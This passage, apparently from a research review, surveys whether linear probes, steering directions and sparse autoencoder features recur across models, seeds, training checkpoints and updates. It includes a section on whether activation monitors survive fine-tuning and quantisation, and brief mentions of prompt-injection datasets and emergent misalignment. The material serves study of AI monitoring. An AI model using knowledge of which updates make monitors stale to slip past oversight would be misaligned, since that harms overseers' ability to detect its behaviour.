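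For truthfulness, the direction at τ had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, but an intermediate direction steered better than either. That gain shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering experiment used the same texts. The best probing and steering directions still differed after this change of texts, and they differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

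To move directions between models, Sadeghi and Becker fitted affine maps, each a matrix plus a constant shift, on 12,800 neutral texts. They fitted a separate map for each direction of travel. Reversing a single map isn't always possible, since a map between models of different widths has no inverse. From model A to model B, the rules are:

- **Steering direction:** δ_B = M(A→B) δ_A
- **Probe weights:** w_B = M(B→A)ᵀ w_A

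These are the rules given earlier for patterns and probe weights, except that the map from B to A replaces the inverse. The constant shift doesn't affect either direction. Suppose B's first entry is twice A's and their second entries are equal. The steering direction (2, −1) in A becomes (4, −1) in B, but probe weights of (2, −1) become (1, −1), because one unit of B's first entry corresponds to half a unit of A's.

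Choosing the wrong rule can make a probe perform much worse on another model. Four probes transferred to Gemma with the steering rule reached at most 17% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes. With the probe rule, they reached 86% to 91%.

The three models form six ordered pairs, or twelve when the two concepts are counted separately. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target model's own mean difference. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the mean difference kept a smaller share than the probe did.

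Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to call a direction strongly shared if it kept at least 80% and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. By these criteria, nine pairs were inconclusive. Only one pair had a strongly shared probe and a weakly shared steering direction. In two pairs both were strongly shared, and most of the others had steering results between the thresholds.

The comparison also favours probes because AUROC changes little near its maximum. Suppose the scores in each class follow a normal distribution and the AUROC is 0.97. If the distance between the class averages, in standard deviations, falls by a third, the AUROC falls only to about 0.90, and the probe seems to keep 84% of its performance. Measured by that distance, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of their performance and beat steering in 9 of the 12 pairs.

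The maps may account for some of the loss in steering. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance in activations for new neutral texts, but only 13% to 47% for the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The twelve pairs also share three models, so they are not independent tests. The results suggest that these models are more alike in how a concept can be read from their activations than in how it can be changed, but they are weak evidence for a general rule.

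Steering can transfer between models even when the directions don't match. Mean differences for sentiment transferred from Llama and Qwen to Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, but they produced 72% and 70% of its steering effect.

### New seeds in Othello models

Models that differ only in their random seed share the same architecture and training data. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained small transformers on Othello, on simpler variants of it, and on Rayworld, an artificial world of moving discs. They compared three seeds for each variant and refitted the probes each time, so the experiment tests whether a variable can still be decoded and edited when the seed changes. It doesn't test whether a probe fitted to one model works on another without refitting.

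Their measure of decodability, Probe Skill, is 1 when a probe makes no errors and 0 when it does no better than a simple guess that ignores the model. It varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.004. To test editing, they changed the activations to represent a different board, for example with one disc flipped, and checked whether the model's predicted moves matched the new board. The Edit Index runs from −1, when the predictions match the old board, to 1, when they match the new one.

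In standard Othello, both reading and editing were reproducible. Across all environments, the Edit Index of successful editing methods had a standard deviation of at most 0.034. For unsuccessful methods, the standard deviation reached 0.42, in a variant where players place discs next to their own and discs are never flipped. A linear probe read the board almost perfectly in that variant, with a Probe Skill of 0.988.

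Much of the large variation came from choosing the best layer and editing strength separately for each seed. Three methods that failed had standard deviations above 0.1. When every seed used the same settings, two of them varied by only 0.05 to 0.07, but the third still varied by 0.32. A probe can therefore have the same accuracy in every run while edits have inconsistent effects.

A variable can be consistently decodable from models that haven't been trained. In a variant where a disc's colour depends only on its square, probes were perfectly accurate on a model with random weights. In most versions of Rayworld, a nonlinear probe did almost as well on an untrained model as on a trained one. A probe's success across seeds is therefore evidence of a learned variable only if the probe does better on the trained models than on untrained ones.

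### Shared cues and shared training data

When a probe trained on one model works unchanged on another, the two models arrange the tested examples compatibly along the direction the probe reads. Dataset cues can produce this result. For example, if unsafe prompts share telltale words, the same probe may work on any two models that represent those words. In Alpman and Altun's experiments, a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.996 on one set of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input to hijack it. The transferred probes reached 0.990 on the same set, so their success there may show only that the models represent similar words.

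Other datasets give stronger evidence. On harmful requests from JBB-Behaviors, two text classifiers reached 0.76 and transferred probes reached 0.95. When the test prompt injections came from a different collection, a classifier using word counts fell to 0.59, one built on a small language model reached 0.79, and transferred probes reached 0.85. The probes seem to detect something more general than vocabulary, but it could still be a correlate of the target, because models trained on similar text may learn the same correlate.

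*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tests how far such agreement depends on shared training text. It uses models trained separately, each on one language. The researchers used sentences paired with their translations to fit a rotation between the English model and each of five others. They then used these rotations to move activations representing countries between models, and tested whether the receiving model output the right capital. The rotated activations had most of the effect of activations taken from the receiving model itself. For English and German, they also tested six other relations without refitting the rotation.

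Models can therefore form compatible representations of facts without training on the same sentences, although texts in different languages describe the same countries and capitals. The transferred activations changed the answers, which is evidence that the receiving models could use the information. It doesn't show that the models retrieve capitals in the same way, since different mechanisms could start from the same representation of a country.

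## Whether geometry and learned features recur across training runs

Transfer tests follow one concept at a time and need labels to check the result. Two other lines of research don't need concept labels. One compares how different models arrange the same inputs. The other uses a second network to pick out directions in a model's activations, then checks whether a rerun finds the same ones. Both have found a good deal that recurs, but what recurs isn't always a direction, which is what a linear probe reads.

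### Two measures of similarity

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they have different training objectives and data, and even if some process text and others images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The more capable the language model, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images.

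Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole arrangements. For each model, researchers subtract the average activation and take the dot product of every pair of inputs, which gives a table K with one row and one column per input. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two models' tables:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

Here ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

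Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are close together. Researchers list each input's k nearest neighbours in each model, find the fraction that the models' lists share, and average that fraction over all inputs. Rotating a model's activations changes neither measure.

Suppose two models have activations with a single entry.

| Input | Model A | Model B | Nearest neighbour in both |
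|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 5 | dog |
| dog | 1 | 6 | cat |
| Paris | 5 | 0 | Rome |
| Rome | 6 | 1 | Paris |
| red | 10 | 10 | blue |
| blue | 11 | 11 | red |

With k = 1, the overlap is 1, but CKA is only 0.26 because the models put the three groups in a different order. With one entry per activation, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns. With k = 2, the overlap falls to 0.5, not far above the 0.4 expected by chance.

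A linear probe for animals works in model A, where a threshold of 3 separates them from everything else. In model B, animals lie between the cities and the colours, so no linear probe can separate them. Two models can therefore have all the same nearest neighbours even though a linear probe can read a concept in only one of them.

Two models can also have high CKA when only one of them represents a given concept. If activations vary equally along 100 directions, and the models store the same information along 99 of them but unrelated information along the last, which could be the direction for truth in one model, their CKA is still 0.99.

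### Correcting for width and depth

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger models can look more alike than they are. One is width. Even when images are paired with the wrong captions, the similarity score CKA is above zero, and it rises with the number of dimensions the activations use. With 1,024 inputs and activations spread evenly over 100 directions in both models, random pairing gives an average CKA of about 0.1. With 400 directions, it gives about 0.4. The chance overlap between the two models' lists of 10 nearest neighbours is about 0.01 at any width.

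The second is depth, because researchers often report the highest score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Picking the highest score inflates the result, just as choosing a probe's best layer does.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling which caption goes with which image, recomputing the highest score over all layer pairs, and repeating this many times. They set a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. If the real score s is above τ, the calibrated score is

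(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

and otherwise it is 0. A perfect score stays at 1.

The comparison covered 204 pairs of vision and language models and used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models' representations seemed to match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart those inputs are.

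Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since models with the same global geometry would have the same neighbourhoods. A correlation of 0.45 is also consistent with some global convergence.

### Links and distances

Unlike nearest-neighbour overlap, CKA is global and depends on numerical distances as well as on which inputs are close. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two properties. For a global measure that ignores numerical distances, it used the overlap between the models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. In the example, model A's tree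 links cat–dog, dog–Paris, Paris–Rome, Rome–red and red–blue. Model B's tree has three of these five links, so the overlap is 0.6.

Across the same 204 model pairs, calibrated tree overlap generally rose with capability, much as neighbour overlap did. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968.

You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well its lengths in the two models, d_A and d_B, agree after rescaling:

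weight = exp(−|ln(d_A / d_B)| / τ)

In this formula, a smaller τ makes the comparison stricter. At τ = 0.1, the weighted scores were 39% of the unweighted ones for neighbours and 35% for trees. At τ = 0.01, both were below 6%. The formula guarantees some fall, since a 10% mismatch in length gets a weight of 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01. The scores' rise with capability also flattened as the comparison became stricter, which is more telling. You et al. conclude that the structure of links converges both locally and globally, while distances converge much less.

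### Whether the correction removes a real trend

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute parts of both accounts. They point out that a minimum spanning tree always links every input to its nearest neighbour. In the example, the three shared links are exactly the nearest-neighbour links, and the links between groups all differ. In real vision and language models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared tree links. The remaining links overlapped more than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grew with model size. Tree overlap therefore adds little to the evidence for global convergence.

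They object to how the calibration treats the highest score over layers. Layers that use more dimensions have higher CKA by chance, and the layer pair with the highest chance CKA tends to set the threshold, even if the real score comes from another pair. Suppose a pair of small models has a score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, while a pair of larger models has 0.55 and 0.35. Calibration turns these scores into 0.38 and 0.31, so the score now falls with model size instead of rising.

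Shi and colleagues found this effect in some families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead compared fixed layers, the middle or the last, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The fixed-layer result is a good reason to doubt the negative result, but weak evidence for a positive one. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so even a perfect trend would arise by chance fairly often.

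The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before rescaling. Without the clipping, the trend for BLOOMZ's middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, the local measure whose trend survives calibration.

Another dispute is about the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) shows that with more candidates, an input's closest matches in a vision model and a language model are each closer to it, but are often no longer the same. Shi and colleagues found that the median overlap between an input's ten nearest neighbors (k = 10) in vision and language models dropped from 0.091 with 256 inputs to 0.0085 with 16,384. Chance overlap fell faster, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. They attribute at least part of the drop to a change in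 scale, because the ten nearest of 16,384 inputs are much closer than the ten nearest of 256. When k grew in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap was close to stable.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions instead of comparing whole arrangements. It takes an activation h and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z has one entry per feature, usually many more entries than h, and the function σ keeps most of them at zero. In the common TopK design, only the k largest can be above zero. Training adjusts the weights until the reconstruction ĥ is close to h. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the set of columns is the dictionary. Researchers name the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them.

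Two autoencoders trained with different seeds list their features in different orders, so researchers have to match the features before comparing them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions had the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

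Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds shared 30% of their 131,000 features. For Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of 32,768 features, two seeds shared 42%. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some unshared features still had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

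### Why match rates differ

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg reported much higher rates. They trained autoencoders on Gemini text embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole text, and at each of three sizes they retrained one autoencoder with a new seed.

| Features in the dictionary | Features active at once | Matched across two seeds |
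|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 (91.8%) |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 (87.0%) |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 (54.5%) |

The share of features that match falls as dictionaries grow, but the number keeps rising. The paper's theory of why this might happen starts from the assumption that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features, or atoms. Under further conditions, a dictionary of m features provably recovers any atom that is common enough compared with all the atoms outside the m most common. Larger dictionaries should then keep the common features and add rarer ones that are harder to recover. Consistent with this, 72.6% of the features in a 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. If the theory is right, a rare concept such as deception is less likely to get a reproducible feature than a common one.

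Size may not account for the whole fall, because the largest dictionary also had twice as many active features, which can itself affect stability. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at once, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. The paper also used a single run to predict which features would be stable, with an AUROC of 0.869.

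Other training choices also affect how many features match between seeds, so a match rate reflects the training method as well as the model. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), at most 3.9% of features matched between seeds when each had to be the other's nearest neighbour, with a similarity of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a penalty on large weights. The share of working features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, but in one setting the number of working features fell from 16,384 to 1,699. By these figures, the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600, so much of the increase in the percentage comes from the smaller total.

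Cosine similarity also doesn't show whether matched features have the same function. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes testing whether editing each feature has the same effect on the model's output. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Features from two autoencoders can fail to match even if they span the same subspace of activation space. Suppose one seed produces three features along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another produces features along (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Every cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.67 or −0.33, so no feature has a match at the usual threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

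In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, changing only the initial weights. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

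The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. As a control, the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and very few of the resulting features were stable. Automatic methods could still produce convincing descriptions of these features, so a plausible description is poor evidence that a feature will recur.

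Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions spanned by the unstable features from one seed, then measured how well these directions accounted for the unstable features from another. The first seed's directions did almost as well as the second seed's own. But by a measure of effective dimension, the unstable features used about 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, so even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length. The similarity is therefore more informative when it holds for the first few directions than for hundreds.

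Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial example to show that shared subspaces can produce this kind of instability. They built data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in the same two-dimensional plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

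### The autoencoder's seed and the language model's seed

All these seed studies keep the language model fixed and change only the autoencoder. The model's activations are therefore identical in every run, and a probe fitted directly to them gives the same scores whichever autoencoder seed researchers use. This means researchers can't treat a low match rate as evidence against a stable variable in the language model, or a high one as evidence that another language model has the variable.

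Testing whether geometry and features recur across training runs requires training the language model itself with a new seed, which changes the activations. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides models trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and reports that performance, internal representations and training dynamics were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Shi and colleagues compared four pairs of Pythia-410M models with different seeds. Neighbour overlap between the paired models hardly changed as the number of inputs grew from 256 to 16,384, unlike the overlap between vision and language models. Individual neurons recur much less. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites a finding that only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal across GPT-2 models with different initial weights.

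Peng and colleagues compared autoencoder features from two different embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron. The two models' feature directions have no shared coordinates, so the researchers matched features by how similarly they responded to the same texts. About 11,000 of 131,072 features had a match in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7, including features for trade tariffs and mechanical bearings. The unmatched features could reflect a difference between the models or between the autoencoders. To distinguish these, researchers could train several autoencoders on each model and check whether features match less often between models than within one.

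Shi and colleagues also studied repeated training in an ordinary linear autoencoder, which is simple enough for proofs. It computes WEx from an input x. W can undo any invertible linear map of the activations Ex, so, as in the identifiability theorems, the data alone can't determine the distances between activations. In their experiments without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs of runs met their standard for agreement on distances, CKA or neighbours, at any amount of training data. With a penalty, pairs agreed reliably when trained on at least 4,096 examples.

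At these sample sizes, every training method produced the same subspace, which contains every pattern of scores that a linear probe without a bias could give to the test inputs. In this network, then, a probe refitted for each run can succeed every time even though the geometry differs between runs. Trained image networks partly departed from the theory. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours even without a penalty.

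### What recurs in each case

The evidence supports recurrence of different units, depending on what changed between the runs.

| Comparison | What changed | What recurred |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and language models | the whole model | neighbourhoods, with global geometry in dispute |
| Pythia-410M models | the language model's seed | neighbourhoods |
| Linear autoencoders | the seed and the training sample | a subspace, and distances under some training methods |
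| Sparse autoencoders on one model | the autoencoder's seed | many individual directions, and subspaces containing many of the others |

Agreement between models on which inputs are neighbours is better evidence about a named concept when that concept strongly affects how the inputs are arranged. Topic probably has a large effect, so models that agree on neighbourhoods are likely to group texts by topic in similar ways. Truth may have very little effect, so "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" could be nearest neighbours in every model, whether or not any of the models has a direction that separates true sentences from false ones.

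## Following a probe through training and model updates

Two checkpoints from one training run are easier to compare than two separately trained models. The later checkpoint starts from the earlier one's weights, so at first both use the same coordinates, and researchers can apply an old probe to the new activations without an alignment map. This tests whether the old probe still works after an update, which anyone who runs a monitor needs to know. It also helps test the last of the six premises, that the variable persists through training.

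### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers can test the new checkpoint with both the frozen old probe and a probe refitted on the new checkpoint's labelled activations. Each probe can succeed or fail, so there are four possible results.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Usual reading | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | the old direction still separates the classes | whether it reads the concept or a correlate, whether the model uses it, and whether the old threshold still works |
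| fails | succeeds | the target is still decodable, but not with the old weights | whether the variable moved, the noise changed, or the new probe reads something else |
| fails | fails | a linear probe can no longer read the target here | whether the information is gone, nonlinear, or at another layer or token |
| succeeds | fails | the refit went wrong, often for lack of labelled examples | little, since the refit could have copied the old weights |

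A frozen probe can fail after an update even if the concept's direction stays the same, because the best weights also depend on the noise. So when only the refitted probe succeeds, it doesn't necessarily mean that the direction has rotated, although people often say it does. In the earlier example, the activation's entries were c + n and n, and the probe (1, −1) cancelled the noise n to return the concept c. If an update turns the second entry into −n, the frozen probe returns c + 2n instead. If c is 1 or −1 and n is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the frozen probe's AUROC falls from 1 to 0.76, while a refitted probe still has an AUROC of 1.

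Comparing patterns instead of weights would show that the direction had not moved. Researchers can also fit an alignment map on unlabelled text and apply the frozen probe through it. Because the map is fitted without labels, it can't pick up a new property from them, as a refitted probe can.

### Bindings in Pythia checkpoints

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed probes through the public checkpoints of several Pythia models. Each prompt paired six names with six one-word tasks, added distracting text, and then asked for the task belonging to one of the names. The pairings were random, so a model could only answer by binding each name to its task within the prompt. The probe read the task from the activation at the end of the question. Guessing among the six tasks would be right 16.7% of the time.

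| Model size | Checkpoints | Rank correlation of probe accuracy with training step | Final probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 9 | −0.24 | near guessing |
| 410M | 10 | 0.47 | near guessing |
| 1B | 14 | 0.89 | 65–71% |
| 1.4B | 7 | 1.00 | 65–71% |
| 6.9B | 7 | 0.96 | 65–71% |

The correlations for the two smallest models were not statistically significant. In the larger models, bindings clearly became easier for the probes to read during training, but that doesn't show they lay along the same directions throughout. Probe accuracy also depends on the set-up. These probes read a fixed middle layer, whereas a second implementation used a layer selected on separate data. In the 1.4B model, the second implementation's accuracy rose from 26.1% to 97.2%, while the model answered at most 61.0% of questions correctly.

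Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether the probe's direction could change the model's answer by steering the model whenever its answer differed from the probe's. They added a vector half as long as the activation, pointing from the model's answer towards the probe's. For comparison, they also steered towards the correct answer and in a random direction. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that each kind of steering corrected.

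| Model | Training step | Towards the correct answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 1.4B | 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 1.4B | 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| 6.9B | 1,000 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| 6.9B | 8,000 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| 6.9B | 143,000 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

Steering towards the probe's answer became much more effective during training, either because the probe's answers improved or because the model responded more strongly to steering. Ravulapalli and Chadha could not separate the two causes because they had only totals, and the steered layer also changed between checkpoints. But the totals do give a minimum for how often the probe was wrong. When the probe's answer is correct, steering towards it makes the same edit as steering towards the correct answer, so any difference between the two must come from cases where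 the probe is wrong. In the 1.4B model at step 8,000, the difference was 61 percentage points, so the probe was wrong on at least 61% of the model's errors. The model could already be steered to the right answer at that point, but the probe rarely supplied it.

Counting only corrected errors also leaves out the right answers that steering made wrong. Across all questions at step 8,000, steering towards the probe's answer lowered the 1.4B model's accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%. At the last checkpoint, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

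### What a correct probe shows about a wrong answer

At the last checkpoint of the 1.4B model, the second implementation's probe found the right task on 95.3% of the questions the model got wrong. This result doesn't by itself show that the information was in the activation but got lost on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple example in which that conclusion is false.

Suppose the right answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the final activation is simply Z, and the model gives the two possible answers the logits (0, Z − 2). The logits are (0, −2) when Z is 0 and (0, −1) when Z is 1. The first logit is always higher, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong when Z is 1. A probe on the activation gives the right answer in all of those cases. But the second logit also determines Z exactly, so the output scores still contain all the information about Z, and the error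 comes from choosing the answer with the highest score.

The fair comparison is therefore between a probe on the final activation and one on the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted both for the 1.4B model and tested them on the model's errors with differently worded prompts. At the last checkpoint, the activation probe was right on 14.0% of 193 errors and the logit probe on 18.1%, and their prediction losses were almost equal. This is only weak evidence that the logits had not lost information, because each probe had just 20 training examples per class and both did poorly on the new wording.

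### When probe accuracy reaches its ceiling

A refitted probe can also do so well that its accuracy can't reflect further change. Wilam probed OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, for Python constructs. The probe for "for" loops, for example, had to distinguish prompts in which "for" begins a loop from prompts in which it has another role, such as in a comment. Across 164 constructs, the median accuracy was 0.653 on a network with random weights and 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint, after about 4 billion tokens. Training continued to 2 trillion tokens, but the median rose only to 0.999.

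The early jump is good evidence that training made the constructs easier to read. After that, neither accuracy nor AUROC could show whether the representation was improving, staying the same or being reorganised. But the probe's median margin, the distance of held-out examples from its boundary, kept changing, from 13.8 at the first trained checkpoint to 16.5 at 84 billion tokens and 14.8 at the end.

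Wilam proposes reading the model's MLP neurons directly instead. For each neuron, the method works as follows:

1. Average the neuron's activation over prompts that contain the construct, and over prompts that use the same word in another role.
2. Express both averages in units of the neuron's usual spread, which ordinary code provides for each kind of position in a prompt.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.

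Suppose a neuron has a usual spread of 0.5 and averages 4.5 on loops and 3.5 on other uses of "for". Its value is (4.5 − 3.5)/0.5 = 2. The values for all 147,456 neurons make up the construct's profile.

Because a profile also depends on the prompts, Wilam generates a second set with the same code structures but new names and surroundings. The distance between the two resulting profiles is the noise unit:

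d = √(2(1 − cos))

where cos is their cosine similarity. The median cosine similarity was 0.986, which gives a noise unit of about 0.17. If a construct's profiles at two checkpoints had a cosine similarity of 0.90, their distance would be 0.45, or about 2.7 noise units.

Profiles kept changing after the probes had reached their ceiling. Between the first two trained checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, the median profile moved by 8.56 noise units. Around 84 billion tokens, it still moved by 3.56 units per 1,000 steps. But the noise unit omits some sources of chance variation, because both sets of prompts share the same code structures. Wilam considers it too small for confidence intervals and computes those by resampling the structures.

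Wilam also set the 5% of neurons with the largest profile values to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted tokens that Python's grammar determines. This raised the loss more than zeroing a random set of the same size, by a median of 0.06 at the first trained checkpoint, 0.25 at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end. The model seems to have relied increasingly on these neurons while probe accuracy stayed flat. The causal test covered only 16 constructs in one model. A changing profile doesn't show that the variable itself is unstable, since different neurons can write the same direction into the residual stream.

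### After further training

Ravulapalli and Chadha also compared frozen and refitted binding probes while a model learned to write code by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792.

Refitting the probes recovered about half of the loss, but this doesn't show that rotation caused that half and lost information caused the rest. In the noise example above, refitting recovered the whole loss even though the concept's direction had not rotated. Ravulapalli and Chadha don't divide the loss this way. They also report that, in a separate measurement, a refitted probe showed no clear trend during code-reward training while the model's own accuracy fell from 59% to 51%, so even the decline in the refitted probes may not be general.

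Further training can also make a variable easier to read. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on bindings rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after the first round of fine-tuning on example responses and barely changed in later rounds.

### Which updates make a probe stale

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) ran the largest comparison of frozen probes. It covers two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, with four targets, six layers and up to twelve updates each. Five probes for every combination made 2,520 tests.

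Some of the updates involved quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that running it uses fewer computing resources. Others were LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original weights unchanged. Developers can keep an adapter separate or merge it into the model. With QLoRA, they train an adapter on top of a quantised model.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
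|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Duan suggests that quantisation leaves probes largely intact because it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. The contrast held in both models. But the tests are far from independent, because they use the same two models and a few adapters. Merging an adapter hardly changes what the model computes, so the merged tests largely repeat the unmerged ones.

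The results also varied by target. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57.1% of tests for personal information, 35.9% for harmfulness, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for what Duan calls refusal-compliance, the distinction between unsafe prompts and safe lookalikes. Some adapters were trained to remove personal information, which may have altered the activations that the personal-information probe reads. Yet adapters trained on refusals did little harm to the refusal-compliance probe, so training a behaviour doesn't always break a probe for it.

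Part of the variation comes from using a fixed drop in AUROC. The refusal-compliance probe started at a median of 0.993 and the personal-information probe at 0.848. If scores follow normal distributions, a drop of 0.05 removes about 35% of the distance between the classes for the first probe and 19% for the second. The median loss of that distance was roughly 8% for refusal-compliance and 31% for personal information. Personal information is still the more fragile target, though by less than the percentages of large drops suggest.

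Refitting usually restored the probes, recovering a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC across 42 cases. Duan then tried to repair frozen probes without labels, using an alignment map from the updated model's activations back to the original's. Of 216 cases, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. Anchored probes, which Bakker and Louizos had also transferred between models, are another way to reduce such losses without new labels.

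A case counted as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or ended above 0.70, which is a lenient standard for a probe that started at 0.95. Typical results were much better. Realigned probes for personal information had AUROCs of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and those for harmfulness slightly exceeded their original score. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made performance worse. Successful realignment is stronger evidence of persistence than a successful refit, because the frozen probe still read the same direction and the map was fitted without labels. It doesn't show that either version of the model used that direction.

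### How far a truth direction moves

Some fine-tuning leaves a probe's direction almost unchanged. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as characters such as Charles Darwin, using 300 question-and-answer pairs for each character. They refitted a truth probe on each fine-tuned model. At layer 30 of 80, the refitted weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original weights. On 14,400 statements run through the Darwin model, the scores of the original and refitted probes had a rank correlation of 0.99.

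This stability depended on the layer and the kind of training. At layer 56, the average similarity was 0.82 for the same kind of fine-tuning, but 0.40 after a more thorough method of character training that also trains the model on self-descriptions written in character. The similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.58 in three models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave more widely. Refitted probes still separated true statements from false ones with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99, even where the weights had changed a great deal.

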